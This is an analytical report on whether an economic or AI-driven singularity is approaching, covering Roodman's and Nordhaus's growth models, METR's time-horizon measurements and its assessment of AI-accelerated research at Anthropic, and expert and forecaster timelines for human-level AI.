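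Yakovenko set the date of peak emissions equal to the singular year for population, rather than estimating it from emissions data, and then fitted the other parts of the curve. He calls the levelling-off that follows an "optimistic assumption". A growing industrial population burned more fossil fuel in the past, but that is no reason to expect emissions to fall on a particular date. When they fall depends more on energy prices and policy than on the number of people.

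### Roodman's model of world output

*Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman, 2020) models the value of the world's annual output since 10,000 BCE. The growth rate in the model depends on the size of the economy and on random shocks, so the model produces a range of possible futures. It gives a 50% chance that output will have reached infinity by 2047. *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, by a colleague of his, derives a more usable figure from the model, a 50% chance that world output will be growing by at least 30% a year by 2043.

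Roodman's model improves on the 1960 method by including random shocks, so a slow century can be attributed to chance. But the long output series adds less independent evidence than it seems to. Most people lived near subsistence until about 1800, so estimates of ancient output are largely estimates of ancient population multiplied by a nearly constant income. Much of the acceleration in the model therefore comes from the period when extra output still led to a larger population.

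A commenter in *Are we approaching the singularity?*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that fast acceleration tends to follow fast acceleration and stagnation tends to follow stagnation, which Roodman left out to keep the model simple. The commenter thinks that about forty years of relative stagnation should delay the forecast by at least 20 to 40 years, moving the median from 2047 to between 2067 and 2087, or later. The estimate is informal, but it shows how much one simplification can affect the date.

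At the end of *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, Roodman considers a future of implosion, in which people cross environmental thresholds or lose control of the inventive process, as they might with AI. He thinks a mixture of explosion and implosion is more likely than either alone. For a planner, the lesson that a system that has sped up this much over its history may be unstable is more defensible than the year 2047. Assuming 2% growth for another century is also an extrapolation.

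### Could AI restore the feedback?

AI might restore the old feedback without a change in birth rates. A richer society could build more chips and run more AI researchers, whose discoveries would make it richer still. Roodman's colleague argues that steady growth since 1880 is no evidence against this, because the models that best explain that steady growth also allow faster-than-exponential growth if more output again produces more workers.

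This argument is much better than extending the hyperbola, because it explains why the trend stopped and what could restart it. But it makes several demanding assumptions. AI systems would have to take over even the tasks that limit research progress, their discoveries would have to more than offset the growing difficulty of making new ones, and companies would have to be able to add AI researchers at a reasonable price. On the last point, AI has an advantage over the old feedback, because building a data centre takes far less time than the twenty-plus years needed to raise and train a human researcher.

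The owners of the machines would also have to keep reinvesting. The population feedback stopped because parents who could afford more children chose not to have them, not because food ran out. Companies and governments might likewise spend their gains on something else, or limit AI research because they think it dangerous. They would probably find this harder than parents did, because a company that stops investing can lose its market to a rival, and parents who had fewer children faced no such competition.

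### Nordhaus's six tests

Nordhaus looked for signs in ordinary economic statistics that the kind of singularity he modelled was coming, rather than extending a curve. He derived six tests from his model, in which computing gradually replaces labour, and applied them to American data, most of it ending between 2012 and 2015. The table gives his verdicts from his January 2017 draft.

| Test | What should happen before a singularity | Verdict | When the trend would reach the singularity |
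|---|---|---|---|
| Substitution between capital and labour | The elasticity is above 1 | Ambiguous | No date |
| Productivity growth | It rises | Negative | No date |
| Capital's share of income | It rises | Positive | About 2100, give or take 20 years |
| Capital compared with output | The ratio rises faster and faster | Negative | No date |
| Information capital's share of all capital | It rises | Positive | More than a century away |
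| Hidden gains from information technology | Productivity speeds up in the industries that use it | Negative | No date |

Nordhaus estimated the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour for American business from 1948 to 2014. He got 1.08 assuming that technical change favoured neither input, and 0.66 allowing for a steady bias towards one of them. Whether the estimate is above or below 1 therefore depends on an assumption that nobody can check directly. *Failed Singularity Model*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, puts the best estimates below 1, a firmer conclusion than Nordhaus drew.

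Even an estimated elasticity of substitution clearly below 1 might not rule out a singularity. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) presents a model in which one can occur although labour and capital are poor substitutes at any given moment. Firms in the model collect data as they produce, the data make machines better at individual tasks, and machines can eventually replace people in each task. More data or more capital alone gives only finite growth, but the two together can make output infinite at a finite date. The result is theoretical and does not show that real firms have enough useful data, but it does show that a test based on today's elasticity could give false reassurance.

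**Productivity growth.** Total factor productivity is the part of output that extra labour and capital can't explain. Its growth in the United States rose from the late nineteenth century to a peak in the 1950s and then fell, averaging 1.0% a year from 2000 to 2014. This is the clearest failure of the six tests, because an economic singularity consists of faster productivity growth. Passing the test would have been weaker evidence for a singularity than failing it is against one, since productivity can also speed up for reasons unrelated to computers.

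Capital's share of income rose by about 0.2 percentage points a year after 1990 and by nearly 0.5 points a year after 2000. In Nordhaus's simulation, economic growth exceeds 20% a year once this share exceeds 80%, which would happen around 2100 at the faster rate. But the rise may have had little to do with computers, because housing and measurement errors account for some of it. The 2100 date is no more reliable than the population curve, because it extrapolates a short trend whose causes are unknown.

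Cheap and rapidly improving computers should make the stock of capital, adjusted for quality, grow ever faster than output. But the ratio of all private capital to output fell by 0.5% a year from 1960 to 1990, by 1.2% a year in the 1990s and by 0.2% a year from 2000 to 2012. The stock of computers did rise relative to output, as the model predicts, by 21% a year in the 1990s and 6% a year after 2000, but computers were too small a part of total capital to change the result.

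Information capital, which consists of information-processing equipment and intellectual property (including software and research), made up 4.6% of private capital in 1960, 9.1% in 1990 and 10.1% in 2012. The share rose, so the test is positive. However, all of the net increase since 1990 came from intellectual property, while the share of computers and similar equipment fell. At the average pace since 1960, information capital would not reach 80% of the total until about 2150.

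Some technologists argue that official statistics miss much of the benefit of computing. Nordhaus replies that if computers were better than the statistics show, industries that use them, such as airlines and steelmakers, would produce more than their recorded inputs could explain, so their measured productivity would grow faster. He found no general acceleration between 1987 and 2014. Only computer and electronics manufacturing had outstanding productivity growth, and that slowed from 11.0% a year before 2000 to 4.5% afterwards.

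That reply covers businesses but not what consumers gain from phones and free websites. Nordhaus puts consumers' purchases of information technology at 2.5% of output and supposes, as an upper limit, that the statistics understate their improvement by 10% a year. He concludes in his draft that this would make measured overall productivity growth only 0.025 percentage points too low, but 2.5% of 10% is 0.25 points. That is quite large beside measured growth of 1%, but still far too small to hide an approaching singularity.

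*Kurzweilomics Revisited* (2026), from the American think tank FAI, examines Kurzweil's bolder version of the same complaint. He estimates that social media gave American users benefits of more than $1 trillion a year but added only about $36 billion of advertising revenue to official output. Counting all of that benefit as output would have made the American economy about 5% larger in 2019. Spread over the fifteen years or so of social media's growth, this would add about 0.3 percentage points a year to economic growth. FAI also points out that benefits that never pass through a market don't help a government pay for pensions.

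The forum discussion lists tests from another version of Nordhaus's paper, with falling capital prices and faster wage growth in place of substitution and hidden gains. These two tests don't change the result, because prices of capital other than computers were falling only slowly, and real wage growth in American business dropped from 2.6% a year in the 1990s to 1.5% a year between 2000 and 2013. The data support Nordhaus's conclusion that the singularity was not near.

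### Bringing the tests up to 2025 and 2026

His data end before modern AI systems existed, so the test results could be out of date. The growth test is the easiest to update, using total output as a rough substitute for productivity. Kurzweil's 2001 argument that the American economy could safely grow by more than 3.5% a year provides a benchmark. FAI found that between 2002 and 2024 growth exceeded that rate only in 2004, during the housing boom, and in 2021, during the recovery from the pandemic. Growth was above 3.5% in most of the quarters of 2025 for which figures were available in January 2026.

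That is a better year than most, but it is not evidence of a new era of growth. FAI fitted a standard model to quarterly growth from late 2020 to 2025 and calculated the range in which 99% of future quarters should fall if nothing fundamental had changed. A quarter of growth at an annual rate of 5% would fall inside that range, while one at 10% would fall well outside it, although a rebound from a war, an epidemic or a financial crisis could also produce a quarter that high. Because the model uses only about five years of data, including the recovery from the pandemic, its range is probably wider than a longer series would give.

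Newer figures can be compared with Nordhaus's trends for the two tests he scored as positive. If capital's share of income kept rising at its pace since 2000, it would be about 5 points higher in 2026 than in 2015. If information capital kept growing at its average pace since 1960, it would make up about 12.5% of private capital in 2026. Figures near these levels would match the slow trends that put the singularity a century away. Much higher figures would suggest a considerably earlier date, especially if productivity growth rose at the same time. A boom in data-centre construction could raise information capital's share without a rise in productivity growth, in which case the higher share would show only that investors expected productivity to grow faster.

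### How much warning the tests could give

Nordhaus expects that any replacement of human labour on a vast scale would give clear signals early enough for people to prepare. That depends on how growth accelerates. On a simple hyperbola, growth reaches 5% a year twenty years before the singular date and 20% a year five years before it. A government that noticed the change at 5% would have fifteen years, less than the working life of a power station, before the economy met Nordhaus's definition. In practice it would have less time, because one quarter at 5% looks like an ordinary boom and statisticians would need several years of such growth to be confident that the trend had changed.

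A sudden break could leave much less time. Machines could become extremely good at most tasks while people still did the few that limited total output. The cheap, automated tasks might then take only a small share of spending, so capital's share of income might hardly move. Productivity growth would speed up when machines took over the remaining tasks, and the tests would turn positive only during the break. Nordhaus derived the tests from a model in which computers gradually replace labour, so they detect that process.

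Participants in the forum discussion drew different conclusions from the same six results. One objected that Nordhaus used a fairly small amount of short-term data and a very opinionated model. On economic arguments alone, this participant would put the probability of a singularity before 2100 below 50%, but still wanted to keep a meaningful probability on an early one. Another thought Nordhaus himself would say 10% or less. The first view is easier to defend, because the negative tests are good evidence only against a singularity that was already well under way in the American economy by 2014, or by 2025 with FAI's figures included. The tests are weak evidence about a technology that could speed up AI research inside a few companies for a year or two before it affected the national accounts.

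## Measurements of AI systems and of their part in AI research

An acceleration that begins inside AI companies should appear in their systems, and in how quickly they build new ones, well before it appears in the national accounts. If AI ability doubles at regular intervals, progress is steady. If the interval shortens once and then stays constant, something has sped progress up, perhaps a new training method or much more funding. Only an interval that keeps shortening would point to an intelligence explosion.

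Cunningham and colleagues set a stricter test. They point out that most technologies feed back into their own production in some way, and that AI has long done so. They call an acceleration self-sustaining only if AI systems can speed up progress without any growth in outside inputs, such as human labour and computing power for training. AI companies have kept adding both, so nobody has yet observed that case directly.

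### Task length as a yardstick

The best-known measurement comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which the model is predicted to succeed half the time. METR times people on more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software. It also runs each model about eight times on every task, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains, and fits an S-shaped curve that relates the chance of success to the logarithm of the task's length. The horizon is where that curve crosses 50%. A model with a 50% horizon of four hours still fails about half of four-hour tasks, and its 80% horizon is much shorter.

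In a January 2026 revision, METR (2026) put the 50% horizon at 3.5 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, and at 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. The horizon doubled every 196 days measured from 2019, every 131 days from 2023 and every 89 days from 2024. Because these periods overlap, a single speed-up around 2024 would produce much the same pattern as continuing acceleration. A correction in March 2026 lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%.

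Later estimates do not show the doubling time shortening further. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) gives a doubling time of about 3.6 months for METR's November 2026 update, compared with 2.9 months in the January figures. METR changed its tasks between the two, so the difference does not prove a slowdown.

METR changed the tasks because the old set had too few long ones to measure the most capable models, and it had warned that values above 16 hours were unreliable. A fitted curve can accurately locate the task length at which a model succeeds half the time only if the model fails a fair number of tasks around that length. For a model that solved nearly everything, the estimate depended on a handful of failures and the assumed shape of the curve. METR therefore reported a value of "at least 16 hours" for Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the AI company Anthropic,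 in spring 2026. Even for values below 16 hours, METR (2026) put the error at about a factor of two in each direction, so a measured horizon of 12 hours could be anywhere from 6 to 24.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published the November update, which includes much longer tasks, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal, relying on a report in The Information, puts the horizon of recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at about a human working week. This second-hand figure fits the earlier trend.

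*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of human time. It found that tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. A rise in the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than a rise from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold. The leading models went through the easier range between 2023 and early 2025, so part of the apparent acceleration in those years may come from the scale. The pace since then is more impressive, because models have kept it up in the harder range.

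A model's time horizon also depends on the kind of work. METR found similar horizons for mathematics, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks in which a model operates a computer by looking at the screen. It estimated Claude 4.5 Sonnet's horizon for making coffee in a real kitchen at about two minutes.

### A broader index

The research organisation Epoch AI combines many tests of AI systems into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best score rose from about 126 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch found that the best score grew about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, at roughly 15 points a year. Using data up to September 2026, Epoch later estimated a rise of 14 points a year since September 2024, so the pace has been roughly steady since the 2024 increase.

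This agrees well with METR's results. According to Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, a five-point rise on the index has corresponded to about one doubling of the 80% time horizon. Fifteen points a year is then a doubling every four months, and the earlier pace of about eight points a year is a doubling every seven or eight months. A straight line on the index therefore represents exponential growth in task length. The agreement is not independent confirmation, because both measures depend heavily on the same sort of test.

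A new training method probably explains the acceleration in 2024 better than a feedback loop does, because the AI systems of that year could do little research unaided. Developers had begun to train models by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for each correct answer. Epoch AI found faster progress on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. It found no acceleration on a fourth measure, which tests models without external tools, but it had only about a year of earlier data. The acceleration may not extend to work that is harder to check.

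### Anthropic's doubled pace

Public indices cover released models, but a feedback loop would appear first in companies' unreleased models. Over eleven weeks from August to October 2026, Anthropic let four METR researchers examine its internal data. They saw test scores for unreleased models, figures on computing and staff, and internal surveys, and they interviewed about fifteen employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the strongest public evidence so far that AI is speeding up AI research.

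Its central estimate is that Anthropic now improves its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) and Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) both report that the figure depends considerably on the method.

| Estimate | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's figure in the system card for its Haiku 5.5 model | 1.7 times |
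| The same index with newer, unreleased models added | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| With models from other companies included | 1.4 times |
| Range across different ways of analysing the tests | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 times (plausibly 1.3 to 3) |

The drop to 1.4 when other companies' models are included suggests that part of the doubling was Anthropic catching up with its rivals, which is how Naam reads the public record. METR also allows that growth in the earlier period may have been unusually low, which would make later growth look faster by comparison. The index consists of tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate how much more useful the models have become.

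METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It tentatively attributes about 80% of the present acceleration to AI, and thinks other causes mattered more in late 2025. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the gain. The two positions are partly compatible, because companies can also spend money on data, staff and chips for experiments, none of which counts as training compute. METR saw internal figures that the economists lacked. But *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) reports that Anthropic removed METR's reasons for crediting AI from the public version, so nobody outside can check them.

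In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that its Claude models, under human supervision, "led" less than 1% of its AI research and development in February and 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to make those ratings. This share is a poor measure of research speed. If the 26% were a share of working time, and Claude did that work instantly while everything else took as long as before, research would go only 1.35 times faster. For research speed to double, most of the gain would have to come from help with the work that people still lead, and Anthropic's staff told METR that assistance matters more than autonomous work.

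Also in September, Anthropic reported in its system card for Claude Opus 5.5 that it had found no sustained doubling of its development speed due to AI. The blogger thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the same card gave a speed-up factor of at least 1.5. By early November the company had told prospective shareholders that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration, which is a doubling plausibly due to AI. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. METR separately reviewed the company's August risk report in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It judged it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed an early warning threshold, but agreed that catastrophic risk from them was low.

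### How much faster the researchers would have to work

Cotra argues that a doubling of overall progress implies a much larger effect on researchers. Progress in AI comes from training compute and from better algorithms, which achieve more with the same compute. If the two used to contribute equally and training compute grows no faster than before, algorithmic progress must triple for overall progress to double. Cotra uses a range of two to three to allow for uncertainty about these contributions and about how much of the speed-up AI caused.

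Better algorithms need both researchers and computing for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally and that quadrupling research labour alone only doubles algorithmic progress. A two- to threefold rise in progress then needs four to nine times the labour. The equal weighting is chosen for convenience, and if labour counted for two-thirds and computing for one-third, three to five times the labour would be enough.

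Because new ideas get steadily harder to find, AI also has to help more each month to maintain the doubled pace. Cotra raises her estimate to about ten for this reason. She compares it to each researcher living ten days for every day that passes outside, which is worth more than having ten colleagues.

Her estimate is close to what Anthropic's employees report. In informal polls, they estimated that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, twice their figure for an earlier model, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* The match deserves little weight. METR regards the polls as very weak evidence, because respondents put little effort into their answers and speeding up individuals does not speed up the company by the same amount. In a review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR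 (2026) had already criticised a staff survey for its sample size, framing and coarse questions.

OpenAI asked its researchers a more demanding question: how much of their team's headcount they would give up to keep AI coding agents (programs that carry out multi-step work on their own) for three months. The median answer was 40%, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* update of November 2026. If 60% of a team with agents is as valuable as the full team without them, each person with agents is worth about 1.7 people without them. In Cotra's model, that would speed up algorithmic progress by only about 30%. The answers are hypothetical and come from a different company, but the gap between 1.7 and 12 shows that self-reports are weak evidence.

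Even a tenfold effect would not by itself mean that the feedback loop can sustain itself. In September 2026, before METR's report, Cunningham and colleagues roughly calculated that the feedback was still too weak. They would presumably revise their estimate upwards now, but METR's data do not contradict their conclusion. A company that keeps adding chips and staff can double its pace even if the loop would fade once it stopped adding them.

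### OpenAI's research tasks

Naam thinks the benchmarks greatly exaggerate what AI can do in real research. OpenAI publishes its agents' success rates on work assigned by its own researchers, grouped by how long the work would take a person. Naam calculates from these rates that the agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes, after allowing for unclear or impossible assignments. He puts the matching figure at Google at about nine minutes. Extrapolations from benchmark scores are 33 and 41 times as long. He also finds that OpenAI's figure grew far more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend predicts.

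His conclusion depends heavily on the choice of 80%. The first two rows below are OpenAI's published figures. The last two come from drawing the kind of curve METR uses through those figures, assuming typical task lengths of three and six hours.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |
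| Implied 50% horizon | about 55 minutes | about 2 hours 20 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | about 13 minutes | about 17 minutes |

OpenAI's data imply that the time horizon at 50% success doubles about every five months, not much slower than METR's trend, but that the horizon at 80% has barely grown. Agents have become much better at long tasks while still failing many short ones, perhaps because short tasks can fail for reasons unrelated to length, such as a vague request or a broken tool. Two points are very few for fitting a curve, and the 80% values lie far outside the range of the data, so the table shows a pattern rather than exact horizons.

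The gap in level is also smaller at 50%. A horizon of a working week on METR's tasks is about 17 times OpenAI's 2 hours 20 minutes. METR times skilled people who are new to a task, and Naam acknowledges that a specialist may be up to ten times faster, which could explain a good part of the difference. He is right that benchmark horizons do not carry over to a laboratory's daily work, but the claim that real-world progress has nearly stalled is much weaker.

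Neither reading shows a feedback loop, because a doubling time of five months is steady exponential growth, and seven months of data are too few to tell whether the doubling time is shortening. OpenAI states in the system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, that this is the first model it has released that meets its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. That classification describes what the model can do, not how much faster research has become.

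### Work that still holds research back

METR saw no evidence that algorithms, computing or data would seriously limit Anthropic's progress over the next twelve months. It has little confidence in this because its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as new information came in. Evidence from other sources points to a different limit, which is the work of choosing what to do and judging whether the result is good.

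Outside the AI companies, Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang studied how AI tools affect software development. MIT Sloan described their results in September 2026 in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* AI raised coding activity by up to 180%, but software releases rose by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match.

Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher writing in his own name, modelled how such figures relate to research speed. If coding took up half of working time before AI, and the other half is a strict bottleneck, faster coding can at most double the amount of useful code. A company whose code output grows far more than that either has a looser bottleneck or is writing code of little value. Other METR researchers dispute his assumptions. The release figures for ordinary software fit the second explanation, but an AI laboratory may differ, since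 much of its code is used to run an experiment once and can be useful without customers.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Peter Kirgis and other researchers gave agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished papers written for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the original authors rejected both results. The researchers repeated one case with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and got a similar outcome. Two cases are too few to estimate a failure rate, and both models are older than the ones on which METR's findings at Anthropic are based. Still, because the original authors judged the results, this is a better test of research quality than most benchmarks.

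METR's November update found the same weakness in newer models. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when models had to design new tests of AI systems, METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. OpenAI's success rates vary similarly with the type of work. Its agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one, and 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models.

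If research continues to need people for judgement, that will limit how much AI can accelerate it, though the acceleration may still be large. Reinforcement learning may improve the models' judgement too, but developers find it harder to apply where nobody can quickly say what counts as success.

### Evidence that the companies control

Nearly all the direct evidence about a loop comes from the companies that would be running it. Anthropic had the right to redact METR's report, and METR says the company removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, arguing that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. He agreed that AI was speeding up the company's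 research but thought it was hard to say by how much.

His second reason is serious, because publishing a method for acceleration could cause the danger METR was looking for. But without publication, readers have to trust METR's judgement, and METR depends on Anthropic for access. As Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) points out, that access is at the company's discretion, unlike a bank examiner's. A company's interests can also conflict, because fast progress attracts investors but can bring the company closer to thresholds at which it has promised to act.

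Full access might still not settle whether the loop can sustain itself. Suppose AI ability first doubles in four months at two companies, but each later doubling takes 5% less time than the last at the first company and 5% more at the second. Progress would eventually run away at the first and gradually fade at the second. After two years, the first would have seen almost seven doublings and the second a little over five, putting the first about three times as far ahead. With an error of a factor of two in each direction, METR's ranges for the two would overlap. The second company could also close the gap by buying more chips, which would make it look the same as the first from outside.

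## Forecasts, surveys and market prices on when it might come

Many of the dates people quote for a singularity are forecasts of an earlier event, the arrival of AI that matches people across a broad range of tasks. Forecasters much less often answer the separate question of whether runaway progress would follow. Someone could, without contradiction, expect human-level AI in 2030 and no singularity at all.

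### Dates for human-level AI

The research group AI Impacts has run the largest surveys of AI researchers. For its fourth, in December 2024, it emailed 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading venues and analysed 1,580 responses, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). It published the results only in September 2026. AI Impacts asked some respondents when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and others when every occupation would be fully automatable. The table gives the year in which the combined forecast reaches a 50% probability.

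| Survey | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | about 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 |

In 2024, the forecast date was 2042 for machines that could do every task and 2098 for machines that could do every occupation. Machines that could do every task could also do every occupation, so the second date should be no later than the first. AI Impacts does not know why the 56-year gap is so large. A planner who quotes only 2042 is relying on one wording of the question. AI Impacts also found that people give later dates when asked how likely the machines are by a given year than when asked for the year in which they reach a given probability.

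The change in forecasts between surveys is more informative than the forecasts themselves, because both dates have come closer since 2022. The largest change was between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 survey, which had 2,778 respondents. The change may be due to the release of ChatGPT between the two surveys, or to AI Impacts inviting authors from six venues instead of two (AI Impacts, *FAQ*).

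Survey forecasts also depend on how analysts process the answers. Each respondent gives only three pairs of years and probabilities. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that analysts therefore have to fit a curve to each set of answers and then combine the curves. If three people put the chance of human-level AI by 2040 at 90%, 30% and 15%, the mean is 45% but the median is 30%.

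About 10% of the people invited in 2024 replied. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that such surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about their field. But AI Impacts thinks its sample has too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less. Researchers at those companies would probably have given earlier dates.

The Forecasting Research Institute questions a standing panel of AI experts and superforecasters, people with unusually good records of predicting events. It counts a commercial system as artificial general intelligence (AGI) only if the system outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The institute asked how likely it was that most of the panel would agree before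 2100 that such a system exists and, if so, in what year.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the answers, collected between 20 April and 11 May 2026. The median expert gave an 80% chance of agreement before 2100 and, if it happens by then, a median year of 2050. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047. News reports often give these years without the condition. Multiplying the experts' 80% by their conditional chance for each year gives an overall chance of roughly 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, passing 50% only in the late 2050s.

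The wording of an earlier question to the same panel made the results easy to misread. The institute described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030 and asked what share of the panel would eventually choose each as the best match for what had happened. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* points out that the institute had reported these shares as the probabilities of each scenario. A forecaster who is certain that progress will be moderate, but expects a fifth of the panel to call it rapid, should answer 20% for rapid even though she gives rapid progress no chance.

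Forecasters on the public site Metaculus expect much earlier dates. In late October 2026, their median was September 2027 for the first "weakly general" AI system and November 2030 for the first general one. Half of the forecast for the general system fell between March 2028 and October 2036. According to a copy of the question in Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, one system has to pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, in which judges try to expose it through text, images and audio. It must also do well on academic and programming questions and assemble a complicated model car. None of this requires original research, so a system could pass without being able to start an intelligence explosion.

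The Metaculus dates have moved back and forth. In early 2025, the median was October 2027 for *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* and April 2030 for *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020). By July 2026 forecasters had moved the two dates to August 2028 and October 2032. Within three months they had moved both most of the way back, making the general AI date two years earlier than it was in July.

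Researchers disagree partly about whether AGI already exists. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews asked 103 published researchers about AGI, which it defined as matching a well-trained person across a wide range of intellectual tasks. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), 22% thought it already existed, and 24% expected it within two years. The sample is small, but even a large survey couldn't give a very meaningful average date if a fifth of respondents thought AGI had already arrived.

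### The AI Futures Project's revisions

The AI Futures Project, a small research group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, forecasts an intelligence explosion directly. In its 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, AI systems take over all coding early in 2027 and become superintelligent within the year. By the start of 2026, the group had pushed autonomous coding back to the early 2030s and superintelligence to 2034, according to HotNews' *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026). In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo then moved his own median for an "automated coder" earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028. The term means a system that a leading company would give up all its human software engineers to keep.

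One of the group's methods can be done by hand. It takes the uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers, and assumes that the uplift minus one doubles at a constant interval. In August 2026 Kokotajlo put the uplift at 2, the doubling time at five months and the uplift of an automated coder at 20. The uplift minus one then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of spring 2028 for the automated coder.

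If the doubling time were 3.5 months, the date would be late 2027. If the present uplift were only 1.04, which Kokotajlo treats as something like a lower bound, it would be spring 2030. A very large disagreement about how useful AI is today therefore moves the forecast by only two years, provided the growth is exponential. That assumption is the weak point, because the growth estimate comes largely from surveys of Anthropic's staff.

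The AI Futures Project also extrapolated AI companies' revenue and METR's time horizons. All three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the same people chose the parameters each time and, as they acknowledge, may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views.

METR's November report on Anthropic changed the forecasts again. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate from it that AI alone was speeding up progress there by a factor of about 1.7. They admit that even their most aggressive forecast, made less than three months earlier, gave less than a 4% chance of that much speedup by November. They now all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, meaning a system so capable that a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than go without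 AI. They put the chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35–65%.

To get these dates, they kept only the simulated futures from their old model that matched METR's estimate, which gave a median of February 2027. When they also required a match with a slower pace in May, the date was later. This procedure is shaky, because a model that gave the observed result such a low chance is probably wrong somewhere, and the few remaining futures come from its least tested part. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028, so the conclusion doesn't depend on the filter alone. However, it relies heavily on data from one company, and METR itself thought a total speed-up of only 1.3 plausible.

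All these dates are forecasts of what is technically possible if nobody deliberately slows AI down. A pause by companies or governments would delay the event without showing the forecasts to be wrong.

### What forecasters expect after human-level AI

AI Impacts has asked survey respondents how likely an argument for an intelligence explosion is to be broadly correct. The argument is that if AI systems did nearly all research and development, the feedback could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. In 2016, 2022 and 2023, about half the respondents, or slightly more, chose "about even" or a higher probability.

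Survey respondents also estimated the chance that global technological improvement would become dramatically faster, for example by a factor of ten, once human-level AI existed. In 2022 the median estimates were 20% within two years of human-level AI and 80% within thirty. Combined with the 2024 survey's date of 2042 for human-level AI, these estimates would make a tenfold acceleration unlikely by 2044 but likely by 2072. The difference matters for climate policy because most of the spending needed to reach net zero by mid-century would come before 2072.

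An older survey found a similar delay. In answers from 2012 and 2013, experts gave an even chance of human-level AI around 2040 to 2050 and expected superintelligence less than thirty years later (Müller and Bostrom, 2025, *Future progress in artificial intelligence*). Metaculus forecasters expect a much shorter gap of 28 months between weakly general AI and superintelligence, down from 42 months in early 2025, but the middle half of their forecast runs from about 8 months to almost 10 years.

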